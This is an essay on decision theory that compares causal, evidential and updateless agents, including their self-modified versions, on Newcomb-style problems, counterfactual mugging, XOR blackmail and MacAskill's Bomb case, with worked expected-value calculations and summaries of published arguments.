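At the second step, a CDT agent considers binding itself to refuse. The researcher's forecast depends on code that the agent can no longer affect, so the agent assigns the virus the same probability d whether or not it binds itself. It expects to lose 100d million dollars if it stays as it is and pays when asked, and 150d million if it binds itself. Binding looks worse, so the agent declines, and the researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent sure of being blackmailed would even pay to avoid the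 modification. Soares and Fallenstein put the price at $49 million, just under the $50 million that it expects the modification to cost.

An earlier chance to modify itself wouldn't help the agent, because the forecast is based on its original code, which somebody wrote before the agent could make any decisions. The son of CDT has the same weakness. So does a version of CDT that chooses whole policies, which refuses ordinary blackmail but pays in the retro version. Anyone who keeps a copy of the original code can exploit this weakness.

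### What changes when the choice is evidence

Now put an EDT agent at the second step. Suppose the researcher forecasts correctly with probability c, whichever way the agent decides. If the agent binds itself, it loses $150 million only when the researcher wrongly expects payment. If it doesn't, it loses $100 million whenever the researcher is right. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are

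- bind: 150(1 − c)
- don't bind: 100c.

Binding is better if the accuracy c is above 60%. At 99%, the agent expects to lose $1.5 million if it binds itself and $99 million if it doesn't. The researcher obtained the code before the agent made its decision, but the decision is still evidence about what the researcher will conclude from that code.

Soares and Fallenstein describe similar reasoning. An instance of the agent run from the original code would consider the same modification and reach the same conclusion, so if the agent modifies itself, that instance does too. They present this as the kind of argument a satisfactory theory should formalise, and they don't attribute it to EDT. But an EDT agent can make the same inference using ordinary conditional probabilities.

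The agent does need to be ignorant of both the forecast and the result of the researcher's calculation. It must not know the forecast yet, because an EDT agent that finds the virus already at work compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. If it has already worked out how the calculation ends, it will learn nothing new from its own decision. Eells's point about self-knowledge applies to choosing a modification as much as to choosing a box.

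### Five agents compared

In the table, "the change" is the moment when the two sons adopt their policies. The other three agents do not change then, so for them the phrase only marks a date.

| Situation | CDT | Son of CDT | EDT | Son of EDT | UDT, early prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box, forecast after the change | Both | One | One | One | One |
| Closed box, forecast before the change | Both | Both | One | One | One |
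| Full box seen after the change, forecast after it | Both | One | Both | One | One |
| Full box seen after the change, forecast before it | Both | Both | Both | One | One |
| Full box seen before the change | Both | Both | Both | Both | One |
| Heads learned after the change, forecast after it | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Heads learned after the change, forecast before it | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
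| Heads learned before the change | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Twin copied after the change | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Twin copied before the change | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The Newcomb boxes hold the usual sums, and the predictor is 99% accurate. When the agent can see into the large box, the predictor bases its decision on what the agent would do on seeing that box full. The coin rows are counterfactual mugging with $10 to pay, $100 to gain and a perfect predictor, and "forecast" there means the prediction that determines the payout after tails. The twins play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that pays each of them 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. UDT here means evidential UDT with a prior from before all the forecasts, observations and copying. Self-modification costs nothing, and each agent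 knows the rules of the problem by the time it modifies itself.

The columns for CDT, EDT and UDT follow from the earlier calculations, and none of them depends on the date of the forecast. An EDT agent departs from UDT's policy only after it has seen the million or heard "heads".

When a CDT agent modifies itself, it judges each policy by what adopting it would cause. If the forecast is still to come, adopting one-boxing causes a full box 99% of the time. If the forecast has already been made, one-boxing on a full box loses $1,000 whenever the box is full. In the coin case, let q be the probability that an earlier forecast has already marked the agent as one that pays. Adopting the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100q, and refusing is worth 0.5 × 100q, so refusing is better by $5 whatever q is. If the forecast is still to come, paying is worth $45 and the agent adopts it. The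 reasoning in the twin rows is the same as at times 1 and 3 in the example from Soares and Fallenstein.

An EDT agent deciding what to turn itself into evaluates each policy by what adopting it would be evidence for. Adopting a policy can be evidence about a prediction made before the change as well as one made after it, so only the timing of the agent's observation matters. If the agent has seen a full box before the change, no policy can make a full box more probable, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If it has already heard "heads", paying loses $10 for certain.

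One of these entries depends on a strong assumption. When the prediction is made before the agent modifies itself, and the agent later sees that the large box is full, the son of EDT takes one box only because the predictor foresaw the modification. A predictor that considered only how the unmodified parent would act would expect it to take both boxes, and so would leave the large box empty. Adopting a different policy would then be no evidence that the box is full, and the parent would have no reason to do it. The coin case also requires an early predictor to foresee how the agent will modify itself, as well as what kind of agent it is to begin with.

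### XOR blackmail

In every row so far where an EDT agent goes wrong, it has learned something that removes a useful correlation. Learning something can also create a harmful correlation. The standard example is XOR blackmail, named after "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version with an agent that invests in the stock market. It gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who predicts the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million if exactly one of these is true:

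- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter
- there is a scandal, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this but doesn't say which of the two is true. Paying neither prevents a scandal nor repairs the damage.

Suppose the letter has arrived. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays, but a CDT agent refuses, because paying can't change whether the scandal has happened and would cost it $100 million.

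Looking at the two policies before any letter arrives gives a very different picture:

| Policy | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, lose $150 million | Letter, lose $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, lose $150 million | No letter, lose nothing | $0.6 million |

The chance of a scandal is 0.4% in both rows. The policy affects only when the letter comes, and an agent that pays will get it 99.6% of the time. An EDT agent can see this too before the letter comes. At that point, adopting the policy of refusing is no evidence of a scandal, so the agent would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refusing. The son of EDT therefore refuses, as UDT does.

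Yudkowsky and Soares use a better-known version, in which the letter asks for $1,000 and the bad news is a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. Their functional agent refuses to pay. If it has termites and has received the letter, it thinks that had it been an agent that pays, the predictor would not have sent the letter, but the termites would still be there.

The usual defences of EDT don't help here, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Eells's defence fails because the letter ties the act to the scandal, so the agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. Another defence, which philosophers call ratification, requires that an act still look best to an agent that is confident of performing it. An EDT agent that is confident it will pay is also confident that there is no scandal. It still thinks that refusing would mean there was one, so paying passes the test.

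The case does need an accurate predictor, and how accurate depends on the stakes. With Soares and Fallenstein's figures, the predictor must be right more than about 99.8% of the time. Scandals are so rare that, with a less accurate predictor, a letter received by an agent that refuses is too likely to be a mistake, so the EDT agent refuses. The termite version works with a much less accurate predictor, because the demand is only a thousandth of the threatened loss. If termites also have a prior probability of 0.4%, a predictor that is right about 53% of the time is enough to make an EDT agent pay.

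David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends managing the news, and compared its followers to ostriches. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him about the theory but think Newcomb's problem was the wrong example, because functional decision theory and Meacham's cohesive theory also recommend one-boxing. They think XOR blackmail suits the complaint better, because an agent following functional decision theory refuses to pay after receiving the letter.

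It also shows that EDT is unstable. Before the letter arrives, the agent would pay a large sum to make itself unable to pay the researcher. Afterward, it would pay up to $50 million to be released from that commitment, since it expects to lose $100 million if it pays the researcher and $150 million if it doesn't. CDT agents do something similar in Newcomb's problem. In Arbital's example, the predictor comes at 7:30 a.m. At 7:00, a CDT agent would pay $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. At 8:00, it would pay $100 to send the assistant away.

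Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable under self-modification "for similar reasons" to CDT. The reasons are similar in that each theory's advice changes over time while the agent's preferences stay the same, but different events cause the change. CDT's advice changes when the agent can no longer influence a forecast or a copy, whereas EDT's changes when the agent learns something whose probability depended on its policy. So a CDT agent need not change its mind when it receives the letter, nor an EDT agent when the forecast in Newcomb's problem is made.

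Choosing a policy in advance solves XOR blackmail because the policy is no evidence about the scandal. Binding doesn't help when the policy itself is a symptom of something bad. Everitt and colleagues show this with a longer version of their parasite problem. Half of all agents carry a parasite that does 10 units of harm unless a doctor removes it for a fee of 4 units. An agent that skips the doctor may later meet a kitten, and infected agents are more likely to pet one. An agent using the action version of EDT values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays the fee. An agent using the policy version treats its policy of not petting a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. This lowers its probability of infection from 50% to about 35% and raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so it doesn't go.

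A son of EDT would make the same mistake if the parasite also influenced which policies agents adopt. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* gives a similar problem, a variant of the case in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. CDT solves this variant, but even updateless EDT does not. Self-modification can therefore remove the losses that an EDT agent foresees, but if the agent already misjudges a policy when it modifies itself, the son of EDT will misjudge it too.

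### Facts learned before the change

The son of EDT and UDT differ in only two rows of the table, where the agent had seen the full box or heard "heads" before it modified itself. Wyeth expects them to behave similarly in practice, except perhaps "around boundary conditions" at the agent's creation. That is plausible for an agent that can modify itself early and expects its important encounters to come later. For an agent that gets the chance late, the boundary depends on what it already knows at that time.

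Son of EDT can earn far less than UDT if agents look into the transparent boxes before they get the chance to change themselves. The predictor foresees that a son of EDT will take both boxes if the large one is full, so 99% of these agents find it empty, and they average $11,000. UDT agents in the same position average $990,010. The few sons of EDT that do find the million get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, because they still act on what they saw before the change. By the time they can change, none of the agents that become sons of EDT has any reason to prefer UDT's policy.

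The son of EDT can agree with UDT even if the agent learned something before modifying itself. Suppose that before the change, a hint about the coin in counterfactual mugging raises the agent's probability of heads from 50% to 80%. Paying is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = $12, so the son of EDT pays, as UDT does. If the hint raises the probability to 95%, paying is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −$4.50, and the son of EDT refuses while UDT still pays. The son of EDT switches from paying to refusing at 10/11, the same limit that applies to an updateless agent's prior. It is in effect an updateless agent whose prior dates from the moment of the change, so changing earlier keeps more of the gains but fixes the policy while the agent knows less.

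Mathematical knowledge works in the same way. If the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin, an EDT agent that worked out the digit before modifying itself will not bind itself to pay on the losing side. Dai's theory goes back to earlier beliefs about mathematics as well as about the world, so an agent that follows it may pay even when the digit is easy to calculate. Wyeth thinks it is useful that the son of EDT can draw on the mathematics it knows when it modifies itself, since an agent may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should modify itself.

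XOR blackmail shows most clearly how a self-modified EDT agent differs from a UDT agent. Suppose an EDT agent first gets the chance to modify itself after receiving the researcher's letter. It still believes that refusing to pay means there is a scandal, so it adopts a policy of paying in response to this letter. It has no such belief about later letters concerning other companies, so it commits to refusing those. It therefore pays the $100 million once, whereas a UDT agent would have refused the first letter too.

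## Should an agent that never bound itself act as if it had?

A woman who has never heard of predictors faces a counterfactual mugging, with the usual $10 to pay and $100 to gain. The predictor tossed its coin this morning, and it landed heads. She believes everything the predictor tells her and is sure she will never meet another.

If she pays, she loses $10 and gets nothing in return. If somebody had explained the game to her at breakfast, she would have bound herself to pay, because that policy was then worth $45. If updatelessness is only a change that agents make to themselves, she missed her chance to make it and should refuse. If it is a basic rule of rational choice, she should pay even though she missed that chance. The two readings differ only for agents that, like her, have not bound themselves.

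### The case for refusing

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) is mainly about agents who treat their own existence, or their place in the world, as evidence about what the world is like. But its central argument applies to any EDT agent that updates. Such an agent ranks the actions open to it. Making a commitment can be one of those actions, and once the agent has made it, the actions it rules out are no longer open. The woman at the door made no commitment, so both paying and refusing are open to her, and refusing is better given everything she knows.

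DiGiovanni tests the argument on a version of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle that he takes from the philosopher R. A. Briggs. Here Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and the scientists offer her one bet on Sunday, before she sleeps, and another each time she wakes. With stakes that fit DiGiovanni's formula, the results are

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$17 | −$14 |
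| The bet on waking | −$19 | +$6 each time |
| Total if she takes every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, the first bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 17 − 0.5 × 14 = $1.50. A Beauty who updates as thirders do gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes. If she also follows EDT, she treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts on every waking, so she values accepting at 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about $1.67. She therefore takes every bet and loses $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

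Critics see this guaranteed loss as proof that EDT and this way of updating don't belong together. DiGiovanni asks instead what Beauty could have done at each point. If she can commit on Sunday, she commits to taking only Sunday's bet and expects to gain $1.50. If she can't, then on waking she has only one bet to decide about, and she thinks tails is more likely. (Turning down Sunday's bet wouldn't have helped, because given that she will accept the later bets, she expects to lose $3.50 without it and $2 with it.) Her inability to commit costs her money, but it doesn't make her decision on waking a mistake. DiGiovanni says the same about counterfactual mugging. An agent that can commit beforehand should commit to paying, but one that is "born into" the problem should refuse.

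Someone might object that an agent simply ought to make the decisions that are best by its prior. DiGiovanni replies that the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist, and he sees no reason to decide as if he were still in the earlier position. He grants that he can't refute someone who accepts the updateless principle as basic. He also thinks that agents should become updateless about what they will learn later, using the probabilities they have when they make the change. So the woman should keep her $10 and then, if she expects more predictors, bind herself to pay the next one.

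### One person, several deciders

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni bases this view on what Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality. On this account, a person on Monday and the same person on Tuesday are separate decision-makers. They share most of their values but have different evidence, and there is no privileged standpoint from which to judge both their choices. Monday's self affects what Tuesday's self should do only in the way another person might. If their choices add up to a loss, as Beauty's do, the loss comes from two decision-makers, neither of whom controlled the total.

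Wolfgang Schwarz uses a similar comparison in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He finds it highly implausible that an agent's separate choices must always combine into the best plan. They may not if the agent's preferences differ from one choice to the next, just as two players' choices may not in a prisoner's dilemma. But he is still puzzled by cases where the agent's basic desires about the world stay the same. DiGiovanni answers that worry by arguing that sharing a goal doesn't help a later self who can no longer advance it. For example, someone looking at two full boxes wants the million as much as ever, but nothing she does now can make it more likely to be there.

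Time-slice rationality allows for commitment. If Monday's self can really force Tuesday's self to leave the $1,000 behind, it should, and Tuesday's self then has nothing to decide. But DiGiovanni thinks that merely intending to leave it doesn't oblige a later self, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else. People do get themselves to the gym by resolving to go, but once they arrive, the effort already made and the prospect of getting fit make it easier to go in than to turn back. He doubts that any resolution would make leaving a visible $1,000 feel better than taking it. He worries that people who rely on such resolutions give up money without having made a real commitment.

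The philosopher Joe Carlsmith appeals to the opposite intuition. In the desert, Parfit's hitchhiker would be glad to wear a bomb that will blow off his arm in the city unless he pays the driver. Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with another case. The hitchhiker's mother, who wants him alive as much as he does, finds him safe in the city, and the frail and harmless driver demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, and the rescued hitchhiker is supposedly in the same position. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the driver stopped because of a forecast about the hitchhiker, not about his mother. If the driver had stopped only because she foresaw the mother burning the money, people who think the hitchhiker should pay would probably think the mother should burn it, so the analogy is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

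### The case for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to take one transparent box if warned in time. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and often money. An agent that simply does what it would have bound itself to do needs neither, which is an advantage when it had no warning.

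They also argue that the correct theory of choice should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test, because its followers would turn themselves into sons of CDT. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory whose followers should replace it as soon as possible is not a strong candidate for the theory of rational choice.

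This argument applies less widely to EDT than it seems to. If the woman at the door turned herself into a son of EDT on the spot, she would still refuse to pay her present visitor, because she already knows how this coin landed. So EDT doesn't imply that she should become a person who pays and then refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that a policy worth adopting before the toss is also worth following for somebody who never adopted it, and DiGiovanni denies that premise.

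Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the argument that agents who follow FDT end up with more of what they want. They say that anyone would be delighted to hear that their daughter follows it, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. William MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that it depends on the daughter's world. If the predictors are long dead and you know what is in the opaque boxes, though she doesn't, you would hope that she follows CDT and takes both. If people burn followers of FDT at the stake, you would hope that she follows anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude cases like the burnings as unfair, because such cases penalise a theory and not a choice. The case of the dead predictors isn't unfair in that way, and it is closer to the situation of the woman at the door, whose coin has already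 landed.

An agent that commits retroactively asks what it would have been good to have bound itself to, and does that, although it never bound itself to anything. The general commitment that Schmied proposes in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* includes this. MacAskill would instead use CDT to evaluate dispositions as well as acts, so that a person can be right to become a cooperator and still act irrationally by cooperating. Schmied objects that MacAskill's proposal fails in counterfactual muggings that nobody anticipated, because an agent that has updated gives no weight to a branch it knows to be unreal.

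It counts as a failure only if the branch that didn't happen should carry weight, which is the point in dispute. Still, people in the habit of honouring commitments they never made would average $45 per visit over many surprise visits from the predictor, and no contract could have covered a visit they didn't foresee. But the gain goes to people who already had the habit before the coin landed. If the woman adopts it after hearing "heads", she loses $10 and knows she will get nothing back from this toss.

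### Whose probabilities should an agent honour?

In an exchange with DiGiovanni in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Wei Dai argued that agents who foresee conflicts with their later selves will want to make themselves updateless. They may not want to fix a particular policy, since their later selves will be better at working out what it should be. Dai added that most agents in the universe will eventually descend from ones that made this change, and found it strange that updating could be philosophically correct if almost nobody was going to do it.

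DiGiovanni saw nothing strange about it. Those agents will refrain from updating because their predecessors bound them, and nobody has bound him. If he made himself updateless today, he would do so using his current probabilities, which already reflect everything he has learned.

Dai then described somebody who isn't yet sure that updatelessness is a good idea. This person resolves that if he ever concludes that it is, he will become updateless by the probabilities he has today, not the ones he has when he makes the change. Nothing seems to stop him from carrying this out. But when the day comes, he may reflect that at fifteen he would have made the same resolution, using his probabilities at that age, if he had known about updatelessness. His not having done so looks like a historical accident that he can now correct, so why shouldn't he act as if he had made the resolution then?

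The choice of date can reverse his decision. Suppose that at age fifteen he gave the coin in a counterfactual mugging a 50% chance of heads, and clues have since raised this to 95%. He should pay if he uses his probabilities from age fifteen, but refuse if he uses today's.

DiGiovanni replied that there was a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical predecessor choosing between plans, which is not his present point of view. To change his mind, someone would have to show that he hadn't learned what he thinks he learned. Another participant asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have this kind of power over them.

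Dai's question is hardest for people who would honour a mere resolution. If a resolution doesn't force anyone to do anything, it can matter only because an earlier self's wishes deserve respect, and it's hard to see why they should deserve it only when the earlier self put them into words. The same reasoning extends from fifteen to ten, and then to probabilities that nobody ever held. DiGiovanni can stop it at the first step by saying that only real bindings count, but then he has to say that the person in Dai's story needn't honour today's resolution either, unless something actually makes him.

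Dai concluded that people don't run a decision theory with a definite algorithm but act on ideas, including philosophical ones, so we can't find out what they should do by asking what their theory recommends. Dai didn't claim to know which prior they should end up with, and DiGiovanni agreed that this was an open question for people as they are.

### A coin that landed a million years ago

In Fallenstein's example of the ancient coin, nobody ever assigned the probabilities that favour paying. In a version from 2014, the predictor would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way, so anyone who has ever seen the sky could tell how the coin landed.

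Like Fallenstein in 2010, DiGiovanni thinks one shouldn't pay. He objects to appeals to updatelessness in cases where no earlier self existed who would have wanted to bind the later one, and notes that there was never a time when he was waiting to learn whether he would exist.

By 2014 Fallenstein thought that one should pay after all, partly because of people who might have existed. If the coin had landed the other way, those of us who see a blue sky would have been only mathematical possibilities. The predictor could still have worked out whether we would pay if asked, and rewarded the people under the green sky accordingly. If merely possible people think "I am conscious, so I exist", update on that and refuse to pay, then real people lose money. Real people cannot be the only ones who reason this way, so Fallenstein concluded that nobody should.

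This explains why a person who cared about both worlds would want reasoners not to treat their own existence as settled. But it is much weaker as advice to someone standing under a blue sky, since no people exist under a green sky to collect the reward. She would have to take seriously that she might be a merely possible person. That is even stranger than suspecting that she is inside the predictor's simulation, because nobody is running a simulation here.

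Fallenstein's other reason was that updating can lead to absurd choices. In one example, a predictor wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a button that, if pressed, kills you and your friends painfully. The predictor does this only if humanity has flourished and it expected you to press, or if humanity has died out and it expected you not to. An agent that updates on having the button and treats its act as evidence takes pressing as a sign that humanity survived, so it presses if it cares enough about humanity. Fallenstein thought this was plainly wrong, because pressing affects only whether you and your friends die.

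The button has the structure of XOR blackmail, and DiGiovanni already accepts EDT's advice to pay there. He points out that once a perfect predictor has sent the letter, it is logically impossible to refuse and find that the disaster didn't happen, and that the agent could have committed itself earlier. He would presumably have to press the button for the same reason, which many people will find hard to accept. But updating alone doesn't lead to pressing it, since an updating CDT agent treats humanity's fate as fixed and leaves the button alone. The example therefore counts against combining updating with evidential reasoning, and it gives a CDT agent no reason to pay for the ancient coin.

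### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and an agent who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if it expected the agent to take Right, and put nothing there if it expected the agent to take Left. It errs once in a trillion trillion times, and it left a note saying that it had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. CDT and EDT recommend taking Right, but according to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left.

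His wording leaves it unclear what the predictor considered. It ran a simulation of the agent, but he doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it saw an empty Left box, it would naturally have taken Left, so the bomb can only be there by mistake. As a commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out, UDT would then recommend taking Right as well. Schmied's version removes the doubt by stipulating that the predictor forecast the response to seeing the bomb. On that rule, if burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, the expected losses before the prediction are

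- take Left on seeing the bomb: D divided by a trillion trillion
- take Right on seeing the bomb: almost exactly $100.

Left is the better policy unless D is more than $100 trillion trillion. If an agent values its life at a billion dollars, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of less than a trillionth of a cent. Out of a trillion trillion agents with that policy, about one burns and each of the others saves $100.

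MacAskill thinks that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of the outcomes of its acts should choose the act with the best outcome. The principle is very plausible. But an updateless agent also violates it by leaving $1,000 in a transparent box or by paying $10 after heads, so anyone who accepts the principle must reject updatelessness even without the bomb case, which is just a more vivid example of the same conflict.

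Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that taking Left in Bomb is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks a decision problem should always come with a definite account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across every situation that account allows, not just the one Bomb describes, where an excellent policy goes wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted this kind of result in a less gruesome case. A blackmailer wants $1,000 to stop a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage, and she starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay. Suppose she wrongly expects this of 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. Their agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when it knows that she has made a mistake and that refusing will cost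 it $1,000,000. It would pay if her error rate were above 0.1%.

On the self-modification reading, an agent can still die in Bomb. An EDT agent that expected such predictors would have bound itself to take Left, and one such agent in a trillion trillion would burn. On this reading, that agent made a very good bet and lost, and when it sees the bomb it has no decision left to make. In Schmied's retelling, the committed agent lunges for Right and finds that it can't take it. For an unbound agent, which does have a choice, MacAskill's verdict is hard to reject. No future predictor will reward it for taking Left, and the agents who save $100 by doing so are in situations it knows it isn't in.

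### Changed beliefs or changed preferences?

Paul Christiano has suggested that much of what people call updatelessness is about keeping one's preferences constant. On this view, the woman at breakfast cares about both of her possible futures in proportion to their probability. Once she hears "heads", she stops caring about the version of her who hears "tails". Her earlier and later selves then conflict because they want different things, but neither has made an error.

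If h and t are the weights she gives to heads and tails, paying is worth 100t − 10h. The weight t falls to zero if she becomes certain of heads, which is a change in her beliefs, or if she keeps her old probabilities but stops caring about the tails branch, which is a change in her preferences. She refuses in both cases, so her refusal doesn't reveal whether her beliefs or her preferences changed.

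Christiano's reading explains why an agent would bind itself beforehand, since most agents try to protect what they care about. It gives an agent whose preferences have already changed much less reason to act as if it had bound itself. Christiano saw no particular reason to return to the values one held before earlier changes, though he thought ordinary moral arguments could still support a good deal of generosity towards one's copies. On this reading, the person in Dai's story has no more reason to restore the probabilities he held at fifteen than the tastes he had then.

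DiGiovanni doesn't accept this reading, because he says that when he forms beliefs about the world, he isn't asking how much he cares about different possible worlds. This seems to describe correctly what most people do when they hear how a coin landed. But a person can believe that it landed heads and still care how her policy would have done after tails. This gives her a reason to pay that doesn't depend on any earlier commitment, and DiGiovanni isn't arguing against people like her.

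### Advice to an agent, or a test of a design?

MacAskill thinks FDT may not be a rival to CDT and EDT. CDT and EDT are accounts of which acts are right, while the case for FDT seems to concern which procedure is best to follow. Similarly, checkmate decides who wins a game of chess, but a player who thought only about checkmate would usually lose. If he is right, we can say that the woman would have done well to be a person who pays, even though paying would be a mistake.

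Demski resists this reconciliation. He agrees that decision theory can be treated as advice to an agent with certain beliefs and options at a certain moment, but he prefers to treat a decision procedure as a design and judge it by how well it does on average over a whole problem. By that test, the procedure that pays after heads is better. He adds that an agent is essentially a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set some of its decisions against others. This would give the woman a reason to pay even though she never bound herself. The reason isn't decisive, since Demski allows that an agent may care only about the world that turns out to be real, and such an agent may refuse.

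DiGiovanni's *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) criticises a method that people on both sides use, which is to start with a firm intuition about what to do in some case and choose a theory that fits it. In his view, the intuition that we should choose an act is only a claim that there are good reasons for it, and we have to find those reasons and consider whether they are convincing in themselves. He suspects that this undermines most arguments from sure losses such as Beauty's. These arguments show that a pattern of choices turns out badly, but they don't identify anything wrong with the agent's preferences at any one point. An agent that dislikes the pattern can keep its present theory and add commitments that the theory already recommends.

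By this standard, neither horror at the bomb nor admiration for agents who get rich can settle what an unbound agent should do. We have to compare the principles behind these reactions. DiGiovanni's example of a reason that needs no further support is that one should prefer an act if it would certainly have better consequences than the alternative. The woman at the door can apply this with what she knows. The updateless principle, that she should do her part in the best plan, also requires her to choose a prior. Demski counts this as a real drawback of UDT, because a decision problem doesn't specify a prior. An agent that never bound itself can't settle the choice as a son of EDT does, by using the prior it had when it modified itself.

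## How much should an agent know before it binds itself?

A son of EDT gains by modifying itself early, but it then depends on beliefs it formed when it knew very little. UDT involves a similar trade-off, because somebody has to decide how early a prior it should use.

Suppose an agent expects a series of counterfactual muggings, each with $10 to pay and $100 to gain. It thinks the predictors are equally likely to use fair coins throughout or coins that land heads 95% of the time. Its overall probability of heads is 72.5%, so if it binds itself today, it will commit to paying, and each mugging is worth 100 − 110 × 0.725 = $20.25. If it waits until it knows which coins they use, it will commit to paying only if they are fair, and each later mugging is worth an average of 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 0 = $22.50. Waiting therefore adds $2.25 per later mugging. But if a mugging happens before the agent binds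 itself, it will refuse to pay after heads and so lose the $20.25 that mugging was worth, which takes nine later muggings to recover.

The agent could avoid this choice by binding itself today to a conditional policy of paying for now and stopping if the coins turn out to be biased. An agent that can foresee what it might learn, and what it should do in each case, usually has no reason to wait. The hard cases arise when the agent's present beliefs are wrong in ways it can't foresee, or when it hasn't had time to think.

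### When evidence can't correct the prior

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth objects that priors are just mistaken beliefs unless they capture something about reality. For an agent that updates, this problem is usually temporary. Wyeth expects agents with reasonable but different priors to agree once they have seen enough evidence. An agent bound to its prior may never recover, because it keeps acting on the mistake whatever it sees.

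*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, uses a version of the game of Chicken that can show how much an agent can lose through such a mistake. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. One driver is Alice. The other is a predictor that foresees her policy and moves first, and she sees its move before making her own. A normal predictor swerves if it expects Alice to dare in response to its daring, and otherwise it dares. A "crazy" predictor dares no matter what. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare.

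If p is her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, then the two policies worth considering have these values:

- always dare: −10p
- swerve if the predictor dares: −1.

The second policy is worth −1 because both kinds of predictor will dare against a driver who gives way. So always daring is better if p is below 1/10.

An updating Alice always swerves when she sees the predictor dare, since −1 is better than −10, so she gets −1 in every meeting. An updateless Alice who thinks that 2% of predictors are crazy will always dare, and she expects to lose 0.2 per meeting. Now suppose that 30% of predictors are crazy. The updateless Alice loses 3 per meeting, three times as much as the updating one. In 100 meetings she expected two crashes and has about thirty. If her prior treats each meeting as a separate 2% risk, none of those crashes will change her policy. She also knows before each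 crash that it will happen, because a normal predictor would have swerved. The updating Alice may have started with the same mistaken prior, but it doesn't add to her losses.

Arguably, a sensible prior would have allowed for a higher proportion of crazy predictors. That helps, but a broad prior can create other problems. Abram Demski has imagined a world of lizards who reward agents according to what those agents would do on Earth. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 1% chance to a lizard world whose inhabitants pay $10,000 to anyone who would burn $10 on Earth. The policy of burning the money is worth 0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 10 = $90.10. The updateless agent therefore burns $10 even after seeing that it is on Earth and not in the lizard world, whereas an updating agent with the same prior keeps its money.

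Wei Dai replied to Demski that ordinary agents have this problem too. Somebody might believe in a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and no amount of evidence will get them to eat one. Dai's remedy in both cases is a reasonable prior, which would give very little weight to such beings. Demski thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents, and a difference between the two examples supports him. The apple-avoider holds a strange belief about the world she lives in, whereas the agent that burns its money no longer believes in the lizards, so correcting its beliefs won't help. Another reader suggested that for every lizard world that rewards burning money there may be one that penalises it. Demski conceded that he had overstated how certain the trouble was, but he doubts that all these possibilities cancel out.

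### How far back should the prior go?

Wyeth found that updateless decision theorists disagree about the point in time from which an agent should judge its policies. On the strongest view, that point is before the agent existed, because other agents may have reasoned about its code when they decided whether to create it. An agent judging from that point would know only what pure reason can establish. Such agents might do well on average across every mathematically possible universe, but Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe that those universes are real. He adds that agents that care only about our universe should outcompete them here.

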